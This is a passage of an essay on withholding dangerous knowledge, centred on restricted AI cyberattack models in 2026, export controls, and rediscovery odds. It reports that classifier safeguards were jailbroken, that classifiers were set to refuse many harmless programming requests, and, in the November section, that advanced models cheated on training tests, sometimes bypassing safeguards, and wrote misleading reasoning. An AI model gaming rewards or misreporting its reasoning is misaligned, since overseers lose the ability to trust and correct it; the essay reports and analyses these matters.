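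## Anthropic, OpenAI and restricted AI models in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write spam and fake news. By 2026 the leading AI companies had models that could find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, with little human help. Anthropic at first gave its strongest model only to organisations it had picked, then released a filtered successor to everyone two months later. The US government then forced that successor offline for more than two weeks. By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their newest models at all.

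### The leak in March

The public learned of Anthropic's model on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that the company had mistakenly left descriptions of it in a data store that anyone could search. They included a draft announcement that called the model Claude Mythos. Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already testing it and described it as "a step change" in performance. Within days the company also leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported this second leak and put the number of files exposed in the first at close to 3,000.

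The two leaks exposed a description of the model and the code of a separate product. They did not include the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a thief would need to run it. A company can be careless with draft blog posts and still guard its weights well. But outsiders had little other evidence of how well Anthropic protected its secrets, and the company was about to ask them to trust it with a tool for breaking into computers.

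### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The developer Willison (2026) quoted its reasoning the same day. Anthropic said Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It said software makers needed time to prepare because it expected such abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

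Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme through which organisations got access. The eleven launch partners were Apple, the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. It set the price for partners at $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) fed into the model and $125 per million tokens the model writes.

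All eleven launch partners are based in the United States. Most of them make software or equipment that many other people run, so their fixes also protect their customers. But organizations outside the group, such as a bank in Brazil or a three-person security firm, had to wait for others to protect them.

Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 new organisations would join, and that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, far more than maintainers could quickly repair. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the new organisations included power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated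 that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The test is a sensible way to ration a scarce defence, and Anthropic stated it publicly. It also favours large organisations, much as Zardoz favoured administrators at big universities and companies. A small hospital would never meet the test, though an intruder could do serious harm there.

### OpenAI's vetted users

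OpenAI restricted its models less. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes how that spring it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model adapted for security work, only to vetted experts. It then made the stronger GPT-5.5 generally available, and by late June had made a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that this version outperformed, on key benchmarks, the Mythos model Anthropic was then restricting.

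Anthropic vetted organisations before giving them any access to Mythos. OpenAI sold its general model to anyone and vetted only people who wanted help with the riskier tasks. OpenAI's scheme could therefore reach defenders whom nobody would have thought to invite, but it had to rely much more on filters because the public was already using a powerful model.

### A filtered model and an unfiltered one

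Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement in June. It had said it would not offer Mythos-level abilities widely until it had "highly robust safeguards". On 9 June it released Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the first model of that class that ordinary customers could use. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model but fewer safeguards.

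Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters as classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block the model when a user seems to want help with an attack. A classifier that stopped only clearly dangerous requests would miss some that a user had disguised, so Anthropic set its classifiers to stop many probably harmless requests as well. Someone who finds a small gap in the filters will then most likely get only one of these harmless requests through, and not one that would be useful to a criminal.

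The margin on Fable 5 was the widest Anthropic had ever used, and the company doubled the number of staff working on such safeguards in the month before the launch. Much of the burden fell on programmers with innocent purposes, because the model refused some of their ordinary requests. Anthropic acknowledged that many users complained.

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from all but a couple of hundred organisations, but it released Fable 5 to the public and blocked some of its uses. Keeping dangerous knowledge secret now depended on a filter that a very large number of people could test, some of whom would try to defeat it for fun. Anthropic said that users would find jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and that it aimed to make the narrow ones harmless and the broad ones hard to discover.

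### Eighteen days of export controls

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order arrived at 5.21 pm, took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

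The government issued the order under its export-control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had offered only spoken evidence. A report from Amazon researchers led to the order. They had got past Fable's filters by prompting the model to identify flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

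Anthropic considered this trivial. In its tests, weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The administration blamed the company's attitude. In the administration's account, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

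Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the example in the report was harmless, but weaker evidence about the filter, because a method that reaches one blocked behaviour might reach others that the researchers did not try. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and Amazon was not a hostile critic, since it was a Glasswing launch partner and sold Claude through its cloud service. But the order went well beyond the problem in the report. It took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer filters.

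The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also raised more false alarms in routine programming. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already strong,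 which makes the shutdown harder to justify.

The company also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers and officials would not have to argue each case from scratch. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they make possible, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first criterion.

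In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The Dutch government had used the same kind of law on Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper in 2012. Export law helps officials in a hurry because it already exists and they can apply it overnight. But it is less suited to the problem because it sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether a customer is a criminal.

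Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". For part of June, however, a cabinet member decided who could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic's list of trusted defenders became a government annex.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic had justified Glasswing as a head start for defenders, so its value depended on how soon others built a similar model. The best public evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take over the network.

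Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. At the end of April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. On shorter, expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that anyone could already use the OpenAI model, and that a smaller, cheaper one did just as well with more help from the person prompting it.

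Anthropic soon regained some ground. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's simulated networks. OpenAI's public service also had safeguards, so criminals who subscribed did not automatically get access to everything the model could do.

Open-weight models are a harder problem, because anyone can download them, run them privately and remove the safeguards, and nobody can withdraw them after release. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this gap might not predict how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

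Within weeks, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights in late July.

| Model | Who could get it | Results on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | The public, with safeguards | Finished 2 of 10 |
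| GLM-5.2 (June) | Anyone, as open weights | Reached step 11 on average |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Anyone, once Moonshot released the weights | Finished 1 of 10, reached step 17 on average |

The simulated network was easier than a real one, as it had no defenders and a planted route for the attacker. Ten attempts are also too few to rank models closely. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 per cent of the time, so Kimi K3's single success does not by itself show that it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Another test does show a large gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models of July. Models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into attacks. The leading models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

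The next Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came closer. On 14 August its developer, Z.ai, said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence, making this a very short staged release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models of this kind within days of the announcement.

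On 29 September a team at Anthropic announced that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The head start over open-weight models had lasted a little under five months, counting from 7 April to the end of August.

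Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap, placing GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The two findings can both be true if GLM-5.3 could build whole attacks unaided, the threshold that worried Anthropic, but not quite as well as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic also had reason to stress the danger because it competes with Z.ai, which gives its model away. Five months is therefore the lower end of a reasonable estimate.

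By then the leading companies had newer models. Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to the release log in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, had taken over a much better defended network in every completed run. This time AISI had not planted a route for them to find. A developer can keep a head start for years, but only if it withholds a new and more dangerous model every few months.

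### An outside review and three dismissals

Most of what outsiders know about restricted models comes from the companies that hold them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got a closer look than most outsiders. Anthropic had published a report arguing that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

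METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

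So the withheld material made a qualified reader's opinion less favourable to Anthropic. The company deserves some credit for showing it to a critic who was free to publish an unfavourable verdict. By contrast, the reviewers of the NSA's cryptography policy in 1980 never saw the secret evidence. But METR saw the material only because Anthropic allowed it to, and the public has to trust METR's description of the examples.

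Such a review also depends on employees talking frankly to the reviewers. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

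Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous knowledge needs rules about what employees may tell outsiders, and it must enforce them even against people who mean well. The same rules can also protect the company from embarrassment. Only someone who knew what the three had disclosed could tell which purpose the rules served here. Whatever OpenAI intended, its remaining staff had seen three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute involving an outside evaluator.

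### Models for internal use only

In November the argument shifted to models that nobody outside the companies could use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous and too few to show how common these views were among thousands of staff.

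The public had seen some of what these models could do. A mathematician at Anthropic had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also connects unreleased models with serious safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

Her sources described two technical problems. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing a safeguard. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models had begun to leave out parts of that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

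Keeping a model inside the company is reasonable protection against criminal misuse, but it does much less about a model that its own developers cannot control. Such a model may be most dangerous inside the company, where it works on the company's code and helps build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson made this point to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

A company that keeps its best model to itself can also use it to speed up its own research, an advantage that earlier groups withholding knowledge seldom had. The gap between insiders and everyone else may then widen without the public seeing it. The physicists who withheld the carbon measurement in 1940, by contrast, could not use it to get ahead of everyone else in physics.

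Anthropic announced limits on itself that partly address this. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI told Mills that it too had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

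Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, as did the work of every rival. The delay may still benefit Anthropic's own security considerably.

### Should private companies be the gatekeepers?

Anthropic could defend its role in April on practical grounds. It knew what Mythos could do before anyone else did, and no law specified what it had to do next. Releasing the model to everybody would have given attackers and defenders access on the same day. Deleting it would have left the flaws in place for another developer's model to find. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could also cut off a partner who misused it. Few critics disputed that some delay was better than none, but they questioned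 the company's motives, its choice of partners and how much power it was gaining.

Some thought the warnings were partly marketing, as they had with GPT-2, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable. In June Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to be outperforming it in several tests. Schneier's remark about the smaller model supports the same point. But AISI, which had nothing to sell, found that no earlier model had completed its simulated attack, and Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a few weeks. Anthropic also gave up two months of public sales, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. The danger was real, though less exclusive to Anthropic than the announcement implied.

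The charge of favouritism is harder to answer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and partners could use Mythos through all three companies' cloud services. Z.ai used the resentment to promote its own model. The reporters Baptista and Chen summarise its argument that makers of open-source software and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving them to a few closed laboratories. Anthropic could reply that the Linux Foundation was a launch partner, that it had donated to open-source security, and that it soon added some 150 organisations, chosen by how much damage an attack on them would do. It also needed partners who could fix widely used software quickly, and those are mostly large companies. None of that helps a small firm that was turned away or never asked, but Z.ai's remedy also gave the same tool to that firm's attackers.

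People who accept everything else Anthropic did still worry about concentrated power. In April the company held both a collection of unfixed flaws in the world's software and the model that had found them, and it alone decided who could see either. The June order showed that the government could overrule the company within an afternoon, without explaining why. Anthropic responded by asking for binding rules that would apply equally to every developer. Such rules would limit its own discretion, but they would bind competitors like Z.ai only if other governments adopted them, and they would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

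## Whether withholding worked

Few of these groups kept their secret as long as they hoped. Independent work by others ended more of the restrictions than leaks did.

| What the group withheld | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission, 1939 | A few weeks | A Paris laboratory found it too and published |
| Fission papers sent to Breit's committee, 1940 | Up to six years | State takeover, then release after the war |
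| IBM's attack on ciphers, 1974 | About 16 years | Independent rediscovery |
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Seven months | Planned end, at Asilomar |
| Details in cryptography papers, 1981 | About a decade, for the whole arrangement | The field outgrew it |
| Software flaws in the Zardoz archive, late 1980s | Two years or so | Theft |
| Details of the Domain Name System flaw, 2008 | 13 days after the fix | Leak |
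| Google's face search, 2011 | About six years | Another company built its own |
| Methods in the bird flu papers, 2011 | About six months | The advisory board reversed its advice |
| Botulinum toxin sequence, 2013 | 14 months | Federal scientists sequenced the bacterium again |
| Full GPT-2 model, 2019 | Nine months | Planned end, after students had copied it |
| Work towards mirror bacteria, 2024 | Almost two years so far | Still in force, by voluntary restraint |
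| AI-redesigned toxins, 2025 | 14 months so far | Still in force |
| Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | Two months | Reconstruction from published papers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Under five months | Rivals built comparable models |
| Two Linux flaws, 2026 | Hours | Someone outside the agreement published one |

Whether a secret lasted long enough matters more than how long it lasted. The people who knew about the Domain Name System flaw kept it secret for as long as they needed to, until the manufacturers had fixes ready. Seven months gave the biologists time to draw up precautions. By the same test, Google's two months of secrecy achieved almost nothing, because no quantum computer could run its circuits yet.

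### The wait for a rediscovery

The formula for the risk to a software embargo also applies to any secret that several groups might find. If each of n groups finds it at an average rate of r per year, the secret survives t years with probability e^(−nrt), and the expected wait for the first rediscovery is 1/(nr) years. This still assumes that the groups work independently and that the rate is constant. If r is 0.05, the expected wait is 20 years with one group, five years with four groups, and one year with twenty.

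A group that plans around the average time before a secret gets out will often lose it sooner. If that average is five years, the secret has an 18 per cent chance of getting out in the first year and a 50 per cent chance of getting out within three and a half years.

Announcing that a solution exists can raise both n and r, as Gidney warned. The hundredfold increase in searchers that he thought possible would cut an expected wait of ten years to about five weeks if all the searchers were equally able. Newcomers are usually less able than the people already in the field, so the real effect would be smaller.

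The rate r also changes for reasons unrelated to the announcement. Copying GPT-2 became cheaper every year, which raised r. Searchers also read the same papers, so one published clue, like the one Schrottenloher used, can help all of them at once.

### How often two people find the same software flaw

Software flaws are the only dangerous knowledge for which researchers have measured rediscovery on a large scale. Two studies from 2017 had very different results.

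In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of about 200 software flaws and the attacks that exploited them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that outsiders found 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year, and fewer than 1 per cent within 90 days. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, that had been reported to the makers of four pieces of software. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it.

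| Software | Flaws in the sample | Share that a second party also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The gap is widest over short periods. Within three months, second parties had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android ones, at least ten times RAND's figure.

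Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. RAND's collection resembled what a sophisticated government might keep for its own operations, and attackers have good reason to prefer flaws that nobody else is likely to find. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported for repair, often while many others were examining the same program with similar tools. Their figure is therefore the better guide for planning an embargo, while RAND's is better for someone keeping a small stock of carefully chosen flaws. RAND's sample was also small and, as Lawfare notes, possibly unusual.

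Neither figure is exact. Herr and colleagues lowered their first estimates because Google's automatic testing system, or the same person, had filed some of the Chrome duplicates. Their figure also misses some rediscoveries, because few people report a flaw after the fix comes out and criminals seldom report one at all. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records list only one as the discoverer. On the other hand, some of the discoveries may not have been independent, because a researcher who finds one flaw in a component draws other researchers to it.

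RAND's data also provide a rough test of the formula. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. If they had come out at a constant rate, a quarter would have done so within 2.0 years and a quarter would have stayed secret for more than 9.6. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* puts the actual figures at about 1.5 and 9.5 years, which is close. But an average of 6.9 years also implies that more than 13 per cent of the flaws would come out each year, over twice the 5.7 per cent that RAND reported. In their conference slides, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon warned that the rate depends heavily on the period examined.

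AI has changed the conditions since then. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws while an embargo was still in force. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. That is one developer's impression of one project, but the share is well above the average Herr and colleagues found.

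Adding searchers shortens the wait for some secrets more than for others. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap AI models on 95 flaws that the security company Aisle had first found with AI. The models were told which files to examine but not what was wrong with them. The best model found 65 flaws in four attempts, and at least one of the ten found 84. If the models had succeeded independently and every flaw had been equally hard, their scores imply that probably no flaw would have been found by all ten or missed by all ten. In fact, all ten found 21 and all ten missed 11. Most of the easy flaws were in web applications, and most of the hard ones were in older infrastructure software. An eleventh model of the same type would therefore add little danger to the hard secrets, and the easy ones it would threaten were already unsafe.

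The effects on users are less clear. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared claims about AI with a decade of public records. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and within months open-weight models matched the leading systems at finding and confirming flaws. But the time from report to fix, and from disclosure to attack, had not noticeably changed. The usual 90-day embargo is based on the assumption that discovery is scarce. Lbath and colleagues give good reason to doubt this, but not yet evidence that attackers have profited on a large scale.

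### When any one holder can publish

Even if a secret's only holder is perfectly reliable, someone else may rediscover it. When several people hold it, any of them can also disclose it. If each of n holders independently discloses it with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The emergency meeting about the Domain Name System flaw involved 16 people. If each had a 1 per cent chance of disclosing the secret, the chance of a leak was 15 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it was 56 per cent. To keep the total below 10 per cent, each person's chance had to be under 0.7 per cent.

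Software embargoes often fail in this way. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) reports that the developers of the operating system OpenBSD published fixes for KRACK, a set of flaws in wireless networking, before other manufacturers were ready. During the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, one company quietly put its fixes in a public code repository and hoped nobody would recognise them.

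Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the problem arises even when every holder wants only the common good. Each holder estimates the value of publishing with some random error. If publication would do harm equal to the typical size (one standard deviation) of those errors, each holder has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With four holders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent. Because the most optimistic holder decides for everybody, adding more well-meaning holders makes a bad decision more likely, an effect called the "unilateralist's curse".

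Bostrom and colleagues propose that each holder become less willing to act alone. Holders can share their reasons, accept a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence as their number grows, because anyone who is about to publish is probably the one who has overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues cite the recombinant DNA moratorium, in which researchers paused until they could decide together. An agreement to stay silent is also vulnerable to the curse, because one holder can spoil it by publishing, as Joliot's laboratory did in 1939.

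One objection to this advice is that it can entrench a majority's mistake. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that the historical record favours acting alone.

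Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones, and that the vote could include outsiders. It is hard to include outsiders in a vote about a secret, because they would have to learn it first. Without them, the voters may be the people with the narrowest view. In 1977 a vote among everyone who knew how to design strong ciphers, including the NSA's staff, might well have favoured silence, and the businesses that needed those ciphers would have had no say.

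The formula also assumes that the holders decide independently, which they rarely do. If they all rely on the same evidence, they will tend to be right or wrong together, so extra holders add little risk. They also influence one another. Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 to himself after talking to OpenAI, and Pegram released Columbia's results after Joliot refused to wait. The outbreak of war in 1939 changed many physicists' minds at once. A group whose members keep talking can therefore keep a secret better than the formula predicts, but the secrecy can also end suddenly, because one publication removes everyone else's reason to stay silent.

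### Who gains from publication

Whether withholding knowledge for a long time did any good depends on who would have used it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps defenders in some fields and attackers in others, so researchers should not apply one field's publication customs to another.

For attackers, the questions are who would have obtained the knowledge anyway and who could use it. Publication matters most to people skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. For defenders, the questions are whether they already know of the danger, whether an effective remedy exists, and how much it costs to spread. Disclosing a software flaw tends to help because the company can often write a fix in weeks and send it to everyone automatically. Other remedies are much more expensive. In 2003 a researcher showed how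 to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Sometimes publication doesn't lead to a remedy at all. A published design for a uranium centrifuge would help a country build bombs without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to favour attackers more often than research on software flaws does, because AI can exploit social habits as well as computer code. They mention criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting a habit of recognising people by voice that is hard to give up.

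Most of the cases fit this argument. Face search fits best, since people can't change their faces, and the published methods helped Clearview far more than they helped the people in its database. The botulinum case also fits, but it shows the opposite situation, because defenders already had a remedy and needed only the strain to test it. The fission physicists had no comparable defence, which supports their caution.

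GPT-2 is a harder test of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. The social weakness it could exploit had no easy fix, yet little misuse followed, probably because few attackers were able or willing to use the model. The framework covers this possibility because it includes questions about attackers. It is less useful for bird flu, where even experts who had read both papers disagreed about their value to health officials.

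IBM's secret shows that the categories depend on point of view. A foreign government that improved its ciphers would be defending itself, but the NSA would lose a source of intelligence. People who disagree about whose security counts will disagree about whether withholding worked, even if they agree on every fact.

The argument about software has also weakened since 2020, because AI can now turn fixes into attacks and find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. Bagnall concludes that simultaneous repairs now matter more, even if keeping a flaw secret has become harder.

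Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each researcher can justify publishing because they expect others to. This advice works best in a field small enough to act together, and is less useful to a company whose rival has already announced a release date.

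### Secrets that nobody outside has heard of

All the cases in the table became public somehow, which makes secrecy look less effective than it may be. Suppose many groups each began keeping a secret ten years ago, such secrets last 20 years on average, and the chance of exposure stays constant over time. Only 39 per cent of the secrets would have come out by now, after an average of about four and a half years. A historian who studied only those cases would conclude that secrets last less than a quarter as long as they do.

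RAND's study is valuable because it avoided part of this problem. Ablon told Threatpost that it was the first study of such flaws that didn't rely on manufactured data or on flaws others had already discovered. No similar dataset exists for pathogens or ciphers. The NSA, which said it had the academics' ideas first, may hold other ideas that nobody outside the agency has found.

Some failures also stay hidden, because a spy who steals a secret does not announce it and a criminal who rediscovers a flaw may use it quietly for years. Herr and colleagues point out that the NSA lost attack tools to a group called the Shadow Brokers, who published them. One of the flaws those tools exploited made the WannaCry worm possible. If the thieves had kept the tools secret, the public record would not show the theft.

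Even if a secret held and no attack followed, the secrecy may not have prevented one. Perhaps nobody wanted to attack, or the discovery was less dangerous than it seemed, as with the botulinum toxin. The cases can show that a restriction failed, and sometimes that it caused delay or expense, but seldom that it prevented a disaster.

### A model that people can use without having a copy

Most earlier groups had to choose between sharing what they held and controlling it. An AI company that hosts its own model can do both, by letting defenders and paying customers use the model without giving them a copy.

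A company that sells access to a model can keep the number of people who hold its weights small, but the number who can try to misuse it grows with every customer. If a million users each have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way round a filter, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. However, a company can fix a gap in a filter, as Anthropic did in June, while nobody can take back a published paper or released weights.

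Guarding the weights also does nothing to stop a rival from training a similar model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the security of model weights and the security of the methods for making them as separate problems. A company could secure its weights completely and still lose its lead. Rivals buy similar chips and follow similar research, so several may reach the same ability within months of each other, much sooner than the formula for independent groups would predict.

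People often use the atomic bomb as a precedent for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists several reasons for caution. Software contains no physical material that can be tracked like uranium, private companies dominate AI whereas states took control of the bomb early, and AI develops much faster. No event has yet created agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Nuclear history also has no equivalent of released model weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost.

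Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because a policy that would fail for AI can be as instructive as one that would work. Some of the works she reviews use the bomb to draw lessons about secrecy. One argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would let a leading AI project's key ideas reach rivals, leaving the project little time to work on safety before they caught up. The warning is reasonable, but it depends on a single case, which can't show whether better security or fewer spies would have changed the outcome.

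Companies that screen synthetic DNA orders are a closer precedent for companies that host AI models than the fission physicists are. Both decide on each request, and both may lose refused customers to less careful suppliers. But a refused DNA customer has to find such a supplier for every order, while someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it without anyone's approval.

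## When outsiders accepted the custodian and when they did not

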